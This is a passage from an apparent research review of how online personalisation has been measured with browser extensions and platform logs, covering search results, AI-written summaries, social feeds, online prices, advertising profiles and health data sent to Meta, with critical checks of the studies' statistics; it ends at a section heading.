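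The study shows that in 2018 and 2020 Google offered committed supporters of both parties similar news sites, and that the two groups chose differently among them. It does not show that Google gave everyone the same results. It had no clean browser repeating each search, and its measures would miss personalisation unrelated to party, such as the local results that Hannák and colleagues found. They would also miss a slant that affected everyone equally, because it would not change the gap between the two groups. The extension ran only on desktop computers, and in 2018 the researchers deliberately recruited many strong partisans, who made up about 63% of the sample.

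### Facebook and X feeds

Social media feeds could differ between people far more than search results do, because a feed has no search term and much of its content depends on the accounts a person follows. In the winter of 2020–21, the American news site The Markup paid people to share their Facebook feeds for its Citizen Browser project.

The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes the tool, a separate desktop application that participants connected to their Facebook accounts. Participants also reported their age, race, gender, location, education and political leanings. According to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer*, 2,601 people contributed data between 1 December 2020 and 2 March 2021, and the application captured their feeds once a day.

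A separate application doesn't need access to a participant's ordinary browser, so researchers can study her feed without seeing her visits to her bank or a health forum. But Citizen Browser captured feeds automatically, whether or not the participant was looking at Facebook. It therefore recorded what Facebook would have shown her at the time, which may differ from what she saw when she opened the site herself.

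In January 2021, when the panel had more than 2,200 members, The Markup compared news about the attack on the US Capitol in the feeds of Trump and Biden voters. Very few stories reached both groups. This is good evidence that the feeds differed, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was political. Many outlets covered the attack, and a daily capture contains only a small sample of a feed, so two randomly chosen halves of the Biden voters might also have had few stories in common. Comparing those halves would have provided a noise control.

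Citizen Browser's comparison also cannot separate Facebook's ranking from people's choice of friends and pages. Studies can separate the two by recording both a ranked and a chronological feed for the same person. In the experiment on X in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues collected both feeds from 784 participants at the start and 599 at the end. They found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news media, so a participant who followed a newspaper could see less of it in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

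Some evidence from before Elon Musk bought Twitter points in the same political direction. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* summarises a study of about two million users by Twitter staff and outside academics. Twitter's ranking boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the study found no such boost for users at the political extremes. X may have changed its ranking since both studies, so neither shows what it favours today.

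### A doubtful figure for overlap

Haim and Nienierza observed the Facebook feeds of only 23 people, but reported that 68% of all public posts also appeared in other participants' feeds, which seems to contradict the idea of separate feeds. If this were right, it would be remarkable, because the participants had little in common apart from speaking German and mostly being well educated.

The numbers in the paper do not support the claim. The plug-in captured 43,410 posts and collected 6,778 of them more than once. Dividing the second number by the first gives

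6,778 / 43,410 ≈ 15.6%.

The two counts may not be in the same units. If 43,410 includes every repeated capture, the number of different posts was lower. For 6,778 to be 68% of the different posts, there would have to have been about

6,778 / 0.68 ≈ 9,970

of them. This is possible if the plug-in captured many posts several times, but Haim and Nienierza do not give the number of different posts or say how they calculated the percentage.

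Even with the right denominator, the figure would measure repetition rather than overlap between people. The plug-in started a new session at every refresh, so it could collect a *Stuttgarter Zeitung* story three times if the story stayed at the top of one person's feed through three refreshes, even if nobody else received it.

The researchers could settle the matter by counting participant codes instead of captures. They would divide the number of different posts that appeared in at least two people's feeds by the total number of different posts. Until someone publishes that calculation, the 68% is not reliable evidence that Facebook users saw much the same content. The lower figure of 15.6% has the same problem with repeated captures.

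### Political content outside news sites

Robertson and colleagues analysed only links to news sites. A team that records only news sites on an allowlist goes further, because it discards everything else. A large browsing study shows how much political content such a team would miss.

*Non-News Websites Expose People to More Political Content Than News Websites* (2024) combined surveys of 7,266 people in three countries with records of more than 106 million web visits. A classifier labelled pages as political or not, including pages on shopping and entertainment sites. News sites accounted for 3.4% of visits, and the political share of those visits ranged from 14% in the Netherlands to 36% in the United States. On all other sites, 1.6% of visits involved political content. Because people visited other sites so much more often, 66% of political visits took place outside news sites.

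For 10,000 visits, these percentages imply roughly the following:

| | News sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 340 | 9,660 |
| Political visits | 80 | 155 |

A news-only allowlist would find 80 of the 235 political visits and miss the other two-thirds. To find the rest, researchers would have to examine 9,660 more pages, about 9,500 of which are not political and some of which are bound to be private. A classifier on the participant's computer could reduce this intrusion, but political pages are so rare outside news sites that even a low error rate would distort the count.

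The share of browsing that counts as political also depends heavily on the definition. In the table it is about 2.4% of all visits, whereas Adam and colleagues found 12% when they searched German-language pages for political terms. Their study ran in spring 2020, early in the pandemic, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies found more political content outside news sites than on them.

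The missing content may well matter, because in the three-country study political content outside news sites was linked to democratic attitudes and behaviour at least as strongly as news was. This is only a correlation, and people who already care about politics may seek it out everywhere.

### AI-written answers above the links

When Robertson and colleagues collected their data, people usually had to click on a Google result to read the news behind it. Google's results page now often includes an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from several websites. People may read the summary and leave without visiting any of those websites.

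Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a Chrome extension to measure the effect of AI Overviews. Between 7 January and 10 February 2026, 1,065 Americans took part for up to two weeks each. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed the AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of its members dropped out or tried to get around the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

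Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who could see the summary clicked on 0.38 ordinary results on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had removed it. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by

(0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 ≈ 38%.

PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks* reports that these AI-generated search summaries reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8% and made searches a third more likely to end without any click. They had no measurable effect on ad clicks or on the number of searches people made.

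For searches that did not trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which strengthens the result because it suggests that their general habits were similar. The effect was concentrated in searches where the summary appeared at the top of the page. In a survey after two weeks, people without the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as people with them, but this doesn't show whether they found correct information.

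The 38% applies to searches of all kinds, so newspapers may have lost more or less than that. The participants were also unusual, because they came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had to use Chrome as their only browser and be fairly active online.

An audit of news in search now has to save the summary's text and linked sources as well as the list of results. If it records only links and clicks, a person who reads three summaries about an election will look like someone who saw news sites and ignored them. Agarwal and Sen's experiment doesn't show whether Google writes different summaries for different people. Paired searches like those of Hannák and colleagues could test this if the researchers compared the wording as well as the links.

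Their extension had more access than most research extensions. Participants had to let it run in Chrome's private windows, which people often use to avoid leaving a record. That may give a fuller count of searches, but it is hard to reconcile with collecting as little data as possible.

### A news app's own records

Many people read news in phone apps, which browser extensions cannot observe. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used a mobile news app's internal logs from January to June 2026 to compare what users said they liked, what the app recommended and what users opened. The logs contained 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

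The recommendations accounted for few clicks. For 11,440 clicks, the logs included a list of articles recommended to that user on the same day. Only 11.29% of these clicks were on an article in the list. If the app had filled each list at random from the articles it recommended to anyone that day, the expected figure would have been 9.13%. The personal lists did better than chance by only about two percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 4.37).

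Most users found articles outside the app's recommendation list. Headline sections led to 65.4% of clicks, category pages to 14.0% and the home feed to 9.3%. An auditor who studied only that list would have missed most of the ways readers reached articles. The logs don't show how much editors or algorithms determined what appeared in those other places.

Stated interests were a better but incomplete guide. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had listed, but the figure was still 62% when the lists were shuffled between users.

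The clicks looked much narrower than the recommendations: the largest category made up 37% of recommended items but 69% of clicks. Users may have rejected the variety the app offered, but the difference could also arise because each user opened far fewer articles than the app recommended, and a small number of articles usually covers fewer categories than a large one. For example, someone who opens two articles can't read about more than two categories, however broad her interests are.

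To correct for this, Park repeatedly drew a random sample of each user's recommendations, equal in size to that user's number of clicks. Park compared recommendations and clicks using normalised entropy, which is 0 when all articles belong to one category and 1 when they are spread evenly across the categories present. The average gap between the two was 0.288 before the correction. With the correction, it was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten. By another measure, which gives more weight to the largest categories, clicks were still somewhat more concentrated than recommendations.

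The same problem may affect one of Robertson and colleagues' findings. In 2020, 7.2% of their participants accounted for 90% of the visits to unreliable sites from Google results, while 25.1% accounted for 90% of the exposure to such sites. People visit far fewer results than Google shows them, so visits would probably look more concentrated even if everyone clicked at random. The study's partisan gaps are differences between averages, so smaller numbers make them less precise but do not bias them.

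Even internal logs do not fully record exposure. Park's data show which articles the app put on a user's list, but not whether they appeared on the user's screen. They also don't show the order of events within a day, so the user may have opened some of the matching articles before the app recommended them.

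## What observation has shown in commerce: prices, rankings and advertisements

Two people look for a hotel room in Lisbon on the same booking site. The site might charge one of them €120 and the other €135 for the same room on the same night. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges people different prices because of who they are. Or the site might quote both people €120 for that room but put a €200 hotel at the top of one person's list. Researchers who study shopping sites call it "price steering" when a site orders products in a way that pushes some people towards more expensive ones. Steering can cost people money, since they often buy from the top of the list, but a tool that only compares the price of each item won't detect it.

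Two prices for the same item are not proof of discrimination either. Jonker, Karsch and colleagues (2023), in *Are some prices more equal than others*, call any such difference price differentiation, and reserve "discrimination" for differences that come from the user's own attributes. Several other causes are common:

- Tax varies by country. An item that costs €100 before tax costs €121 in the Netherlands and €119 in Germany.
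- Prices change with time and stock, and flight prices can change within a minute.
- Shops make mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a late update.
- Some sites run random price tests, which assign shoppers to different prices by chance to see how many still buy.

Location is a borderline case of personalisation, as it is in search, because a shop can charge more in Finland than in Brazil without profiling the visitor.

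### How $heriff compared prices

The browser extension $heriff let shoppers check for themselves whether other people saw the same price. Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, describe how it worked:

1. The shopper highlighted the price on a product page and clicked a button.
2. The extension sent the page's address to 14 computers in Europe and the Americas.
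3. These computers requested the page at almost the same time and saved what they received.
4. The software used the highlighted price to find the corresponding price in each copy.
5. The shopper saw the prices from the different places, and the researchers kept the pages.

Because shoppers highlighted the price themselves, the researchers didn't have to write a selector for each shop to handle its layout and distinguish the product's price from those of recommended items. The method also limited what the researchers captured, because shoppers chose which pages to submit. However, a page's address doesn't always include options such as size or colour, so the other computers sometimes retrieved the price of a different version of the product.

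When prices were in different currencies, the researchers kept only differences too large for any exchange rate in their data to explain. For example, if a shop charged €100 in Spain and $111 in the United States on a day when the euro traded between $1.10 and $1.12, they would have ignored the gap because the exchange rate alone could explain it. They also checked by hand that tax and shipping did not cause the differences they kept.

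Between January and May 2013, 340 people in 18 countries made 1,500 price checks on 600 sites. The researchers then chose 21 retailers, mostly ones where these checks had found price differences, and collected prices for up to 100 products from each retailer daily for a week. At most of these retailers, the highest price for a product was 10–30% above the lowest. Some cheap products cost three times as much in one place as in another. Because the researchers mostly chose retailers with known price differences, these figures don't show how common such differences were.

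Location explained much of the variation. Finland was usually among the most expensive places, and the home improvement chain Home Depot charged different prices in different American cities. When Mikians and colleagues kept time and place constant and compared invented profiles of a wealthy shopper and a thrifty one, they found no price differences. Amazon's e-book prices varied between logged-in users, but with no clear pattern.

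The 14 computers had no real customers' histories, so they were poorly suited to finding prices based on a profile. Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues (2017), in *Who is fiddling with prices*, built a version that also sent requests through other users' browsers. It isolated these requests so that they left no trace in those users' browsing histories or in the shop's records about them. Without that protection, a user whose browser checked the price of a pram for someone else might have started seeing advertisements for prams.

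About 1,000 people used the new version over several months. Jonker and colleagues report that the new version found location-based price differences at 76 of 1,994 services (3.8%). Several retailers also charged people in the same country different prices, but Iordanou and colleagues attributed this to random tests rather than personal data.

### Prices and rankings in 2014

The team that measured personalisation on Google also studied shopping. For *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) recruited 300 Americans, 100 each for shops, hotels and rental cars. Participants' browsers ran 20 searches on each site through the researchers' proxy. As in the Google study, the proxy paired each search with two from clean browsers.

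To detect steering, the researchers needed a measure that rises when expensive products move up the list. They used discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the prices but gives less weight to those further down:

*DCG* = *p*₁ + *p*₂/log₂ 2 + *p*₃/log₂ 3 + …

Here *p*₁ is the price of the first product listed, *p*₂ the price of the second, and so on. If three hotels cost $300, $200 and $100, listing the most expensive first gives 300 + 200 + 63 = 563. Listing the cheapest first gives 100 + 200 + 189 = 489. Dividing by the highest possible score, 563, puts the second list at 0.87 on a scale where 1 means "most expensive first". One weakness of the formula is that it counts the top two places equally, because log₂ 2 is 1, so swapping them doesn't change the score.

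The researchers found some personalisation for real users on nine of 16 sites, although the paper's introduction says eight. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but some of the differences were large. One participant saw a hotel for $633 while both clean browsers saw it for $565. At Sears, participants tended to see cheaper products near the top of the results than the clean browsers did.

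The team explained in an article for TechCentral that it did not know the participants' histories. It therefore looked for the triggers with sock puppets that differed in one detail.

| Site | What changed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | About 5% of hotels cost less, by $12 on average at Cheaptickets | Logging in |
| Travelocity | About 5% of hotels cost roughly $15 less | Apple's mobile browser |
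| Home Depot | More expensive products appeared in the results | Mobile browsers |
| Priceline | Hotels appeared in a different order, unrelated to price | Earlier clicks on or bookings of cheap rooms |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | More expensive hotels appeared near the top for some visitors | Random assignment to a group |

The Expedia result shows how easily a random test can look like personalisation. Two browsers set up identically never received the same results, yet each consistently matched some browsers that were set up differently. The researchers suspected that Expedia was using cookies to divide visitors into groups. They checked this with a browser that deleted its cookies after every search, and its results switched among three sets. Hannak and colleagues counted this as personalisation because the group depended on a cookie. But a cookie that records only a random assignment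 contains nothing about the person's tastes or income, so the grouping was not personalisation in the sense used here.

Orbitz confirmed that it and Cheaptickets offered discounts to members, but objected to the description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed that description. Expedia confirmed that it ran random tests. It denied charging people different prices for rental cars and could not explain the differences the researchers had found. Another unexplained result is that, where prices differed noticeably, real users on average saw higher prices than the clean browsers, whereas the clearest price effects in the controlled tests were discounts.

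These findings are from the spring of 2014, and the sites may work differently now. More recent evidence also suggests that the device affects prices. Jonker and colleagues compared prices for 824 flights over 38 days on the websites and apps of five travel companies. They found strong signs that more than half of the companies set different prices across outlets such as apps, mobile sites and national versions of a website. Volunteers with different devices may therefore see different prices even if the seller knows nothing else about them.

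### The Instacart price tests

The best-known recent evidence comes from a September 2025 investigation of Instacart, which delivers groceries from supermarkets, by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five tests at Safeway and Target stores with 437 volunteers. In each test, volunteers filled identical baskets of 18 to 20 products from the same store at the same time. They bought nothing and recorded the prices in screenshots, so the investigators saw their baskets but not their other browsing.

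Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* (2025) analysed 193 submissions. Of the products tested, 74% had more than one price. One carton of eggs had five, from $3.99 to $4.79. 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) reported that at a Seattle store, some shoppers saw a box of crackers for $3.99 and others for $4.89, a difference of 23%. In some cases shoppers saw the same sale price but different "original" prices, so the discount looked larger to some than to others.

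Because the store, the products and the time were the same, this is strong evidence that Instacart showed people different prices, but much weaker evidence that the prices depended on who they were. Shoppers at each store fell into four to eight groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices. Random assignment would produce that pattern, but so would sorting customers by income or shopping habits.

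Instacart told the investigators that it assigned customers to groups at random and used no personal or demographic data. Gardner and Gedye point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary, Eversight, mention purchase history, age, gender and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. The patents show what the companies considered doing, but not whether they did it. The investigators could have learned more by opening many identical new accounts. If those accounts had also fallen into different groups, chance would have explained at least part of the variation.

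Two of the headline figures also need careful interpretation. Gardner and Gedye report that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. But if Instacart had divided people at random into eight equal groups, seven of them, or 87.5% of shoppers, would have paid more than the cheapest group. The estimate that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year applies only to a family that is charged the higher prices all year. If Instacart reassigned people from time to time, high and low prices would partly cancel out.

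Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, much as shops charge different prices at different branches. According to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*, the company promised that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would see the same prices. Researchers could check that promise by repeating the volunteer test.

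### New rules on personalised prices

Whether a company bases prices on personal data or assigns them at random now also matters legally. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published on 19 August, concerns prices based on personal data, such as an estimate of how much someone is willing to pay. The agency argues that in markets where such prices are unusual, they contradict what consumers reasonably expect. One of its examples, which FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026) quotes, is a grocery chain that charges a household more for milk because its data show that several children live there.

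The FTC said it lacked the authority to ban personalised prices but would act against companies that failed to disclose them, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026). A truly random test like the one Instacart described might fall outside the proposed policy, because it uses no personal data.

The agency had already examined companies that supply pricing technology. In 2024, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, it ordered several of them to provide information about what it called "surveillance pricing", a term its current chair rejects. The resulting report of January 2025 covered groceries, clothing and online retail more broadly, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

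Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed bans on surveillance pricing, according to Consumer Reports, and the law firm Paul Weiss reports that New York has also legislated. New York's law requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. An extension could easily record these notices, but if one were missing, researchers would still have to find out whether the price was personalised before they could tell whether the seller had complied.

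### What advertising companies think people like

Advertisements are easier to record than prices, because an extension can save each one as it appears. It is harder to find out what the advertising company had inferred about the person who saw it, though some companies let people view their inferred interests. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) used an extension to collect these interest profiles from 220 people, 138 in the United States and 82 at a Pakistani university. The profiles came from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate, which sell information for targeting advertisements. The extension also collected up to 100 days of browsing history and Google searches.

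The researchers then sorted the interests and the visited websites into the same categories, so that "tennis" and "Wimbledon" could both count as sport. This let them estimate how much of a profile a person's recent online activity could explain.

| Company | Average number of interests per person | Share of a typical profile that recent activity could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 524 | Up to 9% |
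| BlueKai | 422 | Almost none |
| Google | 42 | 45%, including searches |
| eXelate | 9 | Almost none |

The companies' profiles of the same person differed. Facebook's profiles were large and included most of the interests in the others, but otherwise one company's profile typically contained no more than a quarter of the interests in another's. Participants said they were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests they rated.

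Bashir and colleagues suggest that much of the unexplained remainder came from data brokers and other devices. Gaps in the records may also explain part of it, because a fifth of participants had ten days or less of browsing history, and the history covered only one desktop browser.

The result also depends on how precisely the categories have to match. Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, used an extension to check 158 people's Google profiles for a week, after every fifth page they visited. Only 33% of the interests matched the pages exactly, but 88% matched at the broadest level, such as "arts and entertainment". Half of the participants' profiles changed in size at least 28 times that week, so a single snapshot like the one Bashir and colleagues took can miss a lot.

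Sensitive interests also made up only 3% of a person's Google profile on average, compared with 9% of the interests Reitinger and colleagues inferred from the pages that person had visited. Researchers who rely on such profiles can't tell whether Google didn't infer other sensitive interests or inferred them but didn't display them.

### Who put the advertisement there

Auditors can instead ignore the profiles and study the pattern of the advertisements, as eyeWnder does with its counts. The extension's designers reported that this method could also detect indirect targeting, in which the product has no obvious connection with the interests of the people it is aimed at. Comparing advertisements with interest profiles would miss such cases.

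Volunteers for the Australian Ad Observatory, which began in 2021, installed an extension that collected the sponsored posts in their Facebook feeds. They also supplied details such as their age and gender. Researchers could then see advertisements that Facebook had shown only to certain groups, and compare what those groups received.

Neither method reveals whether the advertiser or the platform selected who saw an ad. An advertiser usually chooses an audience, such as all adults in a city. The platform then predicts how likely each person is to respond and runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The winner often depends on both the bid and the prediction.

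Suppose a bicycle shop offers €1 per click and asks to reach every adult in a city. The platform estimates that one man has a 2% chance of clicking and one woman a 0.5% chance. Showing him the advertisement is then worth 2 cents to the platform, and showing it to her is worth half a cent. If a rival's advertisement is worth 1 cent in both cases, the platform shows the shop's advertisement only to him.

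The result could be the same if the platform gave both of them a 2% chance. A cosmetics company that wants to reach women might outbid the bicycle shop with an offer worth 3 cents for her. Or the shop might have asked to reach only men. In all three cases, the participants' extensions would record a bicycle advertisement for him and none for her.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a US state agency's Google campaign for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google consistently delivered more of the advertisements to users it had labelled male. Because the researchers worked with the advertiser, they knew that it had not intended this, which they could not have learned from the screens of people who saw the advertisements. Part of the imbalance may have come from men and women searching for different things.

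The same uncertainty applies to Robin's Facebook records, in which men were more likely than women to see posts from the car industry. Car companies may have targeted men, Facebook may have predicted that men would respond, or other advertisers may have outbid the car companies for women's attention. Some of the men may also have followed car companies. eyeWnder has a similar limitation, because an advertisement that the platform shows mainly to a few people can look like one that the advertiser aimed at them.

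### Why commerce strains an allowlist

Suppose a participant looks at a suitcase in an online shop on Monday and sees an advertisement for the same suitcase in the *City Gazette* on Wednesday. An extension limited to news sites would record the advertisement but not the visit that probably caused it. To connect the visit and the advertisement, researchers need both sites on the allowlist and records that link both events to the same person.

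Researchers using an allowlist also need to have listed the right shop in advance. The 220 participants in Bashir and colleagues' study had visited 41,751 different domains, any of which might have contributed to an advertising profile. Robin's planned list of several hundred sites would have covered around 1% of that number, though a larger share of visits, since people return to popular sites. Adding more shops increases the risk of capturing home addresses, payment details and purchases that people prefer to keep private. This helps explain why Robin's designers expected their allowlist to harm research on commerce more than research on politics.

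An extension could match advertisements to viewed products on the participant's computer. It could keep each product she viewed on a list for two weeks, compare each advertisement with the list, and send the researchers only "match" or "no match" and the number of days between the viewing and the advertisement. The researchers would learn how often people saw advertisements for products they had viewed on other sites, without receiving the lists. The extension would still need permission to read pages on many shopping sites, and participants would have to trust it with that access.

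Even complete browser records would leave out some causes of personalisation. BlueKai combined web tracking with data from banks and loyalty cards, so an advertisement could be based on a supermarket purchase.

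## What observation has shown in health

Someone with diabetes may come across health information in Google's answer to a question about symptoms, an online pharmacy's list of glucose meters, a friend's Facebook post or an advertisement beside an unrelated news story. Researchers who recorded only an allowlist of health websites would miss nearly all of this. To capture it, they would have to observe the person's searches, shopping and social media, which also contain a lot of other private information.

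Records of health browsing are also hard to make harmless. In a news study, researchers can discard a page's text and keep its address, but the address of a health page often contains the name of a disease. Rauti, Salmi and colleagues explain in *Toward Transparent Web Browsing* that such an address or search term becomes dangerous when combined with something that identifies the visitor, such as a network address. A company that receives both may be able to infer an illness and, over time, a medical history. Researchers who can link page addresses to participants hold the same combination, which is one reason Robin's team needed explicit consent. Researchers can also infer the wrong thing, because someone who reads about Alzheimer's disease may be worried about a parent.

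### Who saw health posts on Facebook

Bol and colleagues used Robin's records to find out who saw health content on Facebook. They had 5,611 posts from January and February 2018, supplied by the 97 people left from a much larger sample. Of these posts, 2,814 were "branded", meaning public posts in the main feed from an organisation's page. The researchers sorted the branded posts into 20 industries. A quarter were about entertainment, and only 62, or 2.2%, were about health.

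For each industry, the researchers tested whether eight characteristics predicted who had seen at least one post. The characteristics were age, gender, education, income, confidence online, trust in online companies and two kinds of knowledge about personalised marketing. The models covered 77 people and produced eight statistically significant results.

| Posts from | More likely to have seen one | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
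|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Older people (per year of age) | 1.08 | 1.02–1.15 |
| Health | Women (ratio for men) | 0.05 | 0.01–0.51 |
| Health | People who trusted online companies (per point out of 7) | 2.17 | 1.00–4.70 |
| Cars | Men | 9.55 | 1.99–45.86 |
| Electronics | Men | 7.73 | 1.72–34.75 |
| Beauty and fashion | Younger people (ratio per year of age) | 0.95 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Political parties | Older people (per year of age) | 1.34 | 1.01–1.79 |
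| Entertainment | People with less education (ratio per level of education) | 0.46 | 0.24–0.89 |

The odds of seeing a post are the chance of seeing it divided by the chance of not seeing it. If a woman had a 50% chance of seeing a health post, an odds ratio of 0.05 would give an otherwise similar man a chance of about 5%. The interval is wide, so his chance could be anywhere from 1% to 34%. An odds ratio of 1.08 per year roughly doubles the odds over ten years.

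In their supplement, Bol and colleagues then added people's ratings of their own health to the model. People who rated their health as poorer were more likely to have seen health posts. Each step towards better health multiplied the odds by 0.31 (interval 0.10 to 0.94). Age was no longer significant in this model, but its odds ratio fell only from 1.08 to 1.06, so the loss of significance doesn't show that health explained the difference between older and younger people.

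### Why seeing a post does not prove targeting

Bol and colleagues concluded that health companies were "clearly targeting specific users". It would be worrying if the companies used people's illnesses to sell them things, but the records can't establish that they did.

A branded post could reach someone's feed because a company had paid to show it to her, because she followed the company's page or because a friend had shared it. Bol and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which had happened. People who are ill may well follow more pages about illness, and their friends may send them articles about it. The study also excluded the advertisements beside the feed, which were the clearest examples of paid content in its data. The health category was broad, and the paper's example of a health post is a popular science item about a creature that can regenerate its brain.

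Bol and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies may have targeted people based on their earlier searches. Previous research had found that women, older people and people in poorer health look for health information online more often, so companies might have reached these groups without knowing anyone's age, gender or state of health.

The analysis also ignored how many posts each person saw. If 2.2% of branded posts concern health and each person sees a random selection of them, someone who sees 10 has a 20% chance of seeing at least one health post, while someone who sees 100 has an 89% chance. A group that used Facebook more would therefore appear to attract more health posts. The researchers could have reduced this problem by including the total number of posts each person saw in the model.

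### Eight significant results in 160 tests

With eight characteristics and 20 industries, Bol and colleagues ran

8 × 20 = 160

tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 160 × 0.05 = 8 significant results even if none of the characteristics made any difference. They found exactly eight.

Some of the eight results may still be real. Eight is the number expected by chance, but because the tests used the same 77 people, chance could easily have produced several more or fewer. The results for men and cars and for men and electronics also passed a stricter 1% threshold, although chance would produce one or two of those. Both fit what is known about how companies advertise, which makes them more believable than equally strong but surprising results.

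Three of the eight results concern health, and that is harder to attribute to chance. If the tests were independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 industries would have three or more significant results by chance is about 11%, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. The result for trust is the weakest of the three because its interval starts at 1.00, the value for no difference. The researchers added the test of people's own health after seeing the main results, so its result needs confirmation from new data.

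A strict correction for 160 tests would require a p-value below 0.05 / 160, or about 0.0003. None of the eight results comes close, since even the one for cars has a p-value of about 0.005. But a study of 77 people would probably miss most real differences at that threshold, as Bol and colleagues' warning about low statistical power implies.

The models were also too complex for so few people. The smaller of the two groups, those who saw a post and those who did not, can include at most 38 of the 77 people. That is fewer than five people per characteristic, while a common rule of thumb is ten. Estimates from such models tend to be unstable and exaggerated. In the model for political parties, the interval for one kind of marketing knowledge runs from 0.78 to 724.

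Bol and colleagues also claim more than their results support when they write that women see posts about fashion and beauty while men see posts about cars and technology. Gender did not significantly predict who saw beauty and fashion posts (odds ratio 0.65 for men, interval 0.17 to 2.51); only age did.

The study is best read as a source of hypotheses. To test the one about health, researchers would need several hundred participants, a record of which posts carried Facebook's "Sponsored" label, a list of the pages each person followed, and a small number of comparisons stated in advance.

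### What hospital websites sent to Facebook

Health information also leaves the browser. In 2022 The Markup used Rally, the research platform from Princeton and Mozilla, to study the Meta Pixel, code that website owners install to measure and target their advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The code runs in the visitor's browser and sends Meta a record of the pages she opens, the buttons she clicks and some of what she types into forms.

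The volunteers' extension copied the messages that the pixel sent to Meta, so The Markup mostly received information that Meta was already getting. According to The Markup's *How We Built a Meta Pixel Inspector* (2022), 5,447 people had joined by 25 April 2022, and 80% of them had visited a site with the pixel. Of the participants who stated their gender, 79% were men, so the study can't show what share of Americans were affected. But one good record is enough to show that a particular website sends medical data to Meta.

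For *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022), The Markup's reporters visited the websites of 100 leading American hospitals. They could test the public pages without volunteers. On 33 of the sites, Meta's tracking pixel sent the company a message when someone clicked to book an appointment. At one hospital in Cleveland, the message included the doctor's name and "pregnancy termination", the search term the reporters had used to find her.

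Patient portals are different because they require a login. The volunteers' records showed that the pixel in the portals of five health systems was sending real patients' information to Meta, including their medicines, allergic reactions and upcoming appointments. In one case it sent the names of the patient and doctor and the time of the appointment. After a volunteer's record exposed the pixel in the portal of Novant Health, in North Carolina, the reporters opened their own account there and found that the pixel also sent the dose of a medicine and the answer to a question about sexual orientation.

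Evidence from inside the portals also mattered legally, because someone who logs in to a portal to see her prescriptions is almost certainly a patient. A court had dismissed an earlier case against Facebook in 2017, partly because the plaintiffs had shown tracking only on public pages, which anyone might read.

On one hospital's booking form, the Meta Pixel hashed the patient's name and contact details before sending them to Meta, but the hashing offered little protection. Meta uses the hashes to match visitors to their Facebook profiles, and The Markup reversed most of its own hashed test data with a free online tool.

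These records prove that Meta's code sent the information, but not that Meta used it to personalise anything. The Markup could not determine whether the data affected anyone's advertisements. Meta said that its filters removed potentially sensitive health data before they could be stored in its advertising systems, although it had told New York investigators that the filters were "not yet operating with complete accuracy". Researchers could test for an effect by using test accounts to book appointments on sites with and without the pixel and comparing the advertisements each account received.

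The findings had quick results. By 15 September 2022, 28 of the 33 hospitals had removed the pixel from their booking pages or stopped it from sending patient information, according to The Markup's *Meta Faces Mounting Questions from Congress on Health Data Privacy* (2022). Novant notified 1.3 million people of a possible data breach. When a US senator asked whether Meta held medical data about its users, the company's chief product officer replied, "Not to my knowledge."

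Patients also sued Meta, and in 2023 a federal judge allowed their wiretapping, privacy and contract claims to proceed (Reuters, *Meta Platforms must face medical privacy class action*, 2023). On 30 October 2026 the court certified four classes of Facebook users (Richards, *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action*, 2026). The plaintiffs can now sue on behalf of everyone in those classes, but the court has not decided whether Meta broke the law. In a similar case, a federal judge in California refused to certify a class because the evidence offered for the whole group amounted to "speculation and conjecture" (Law360, *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row*).

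### Visits to unreliable health sites

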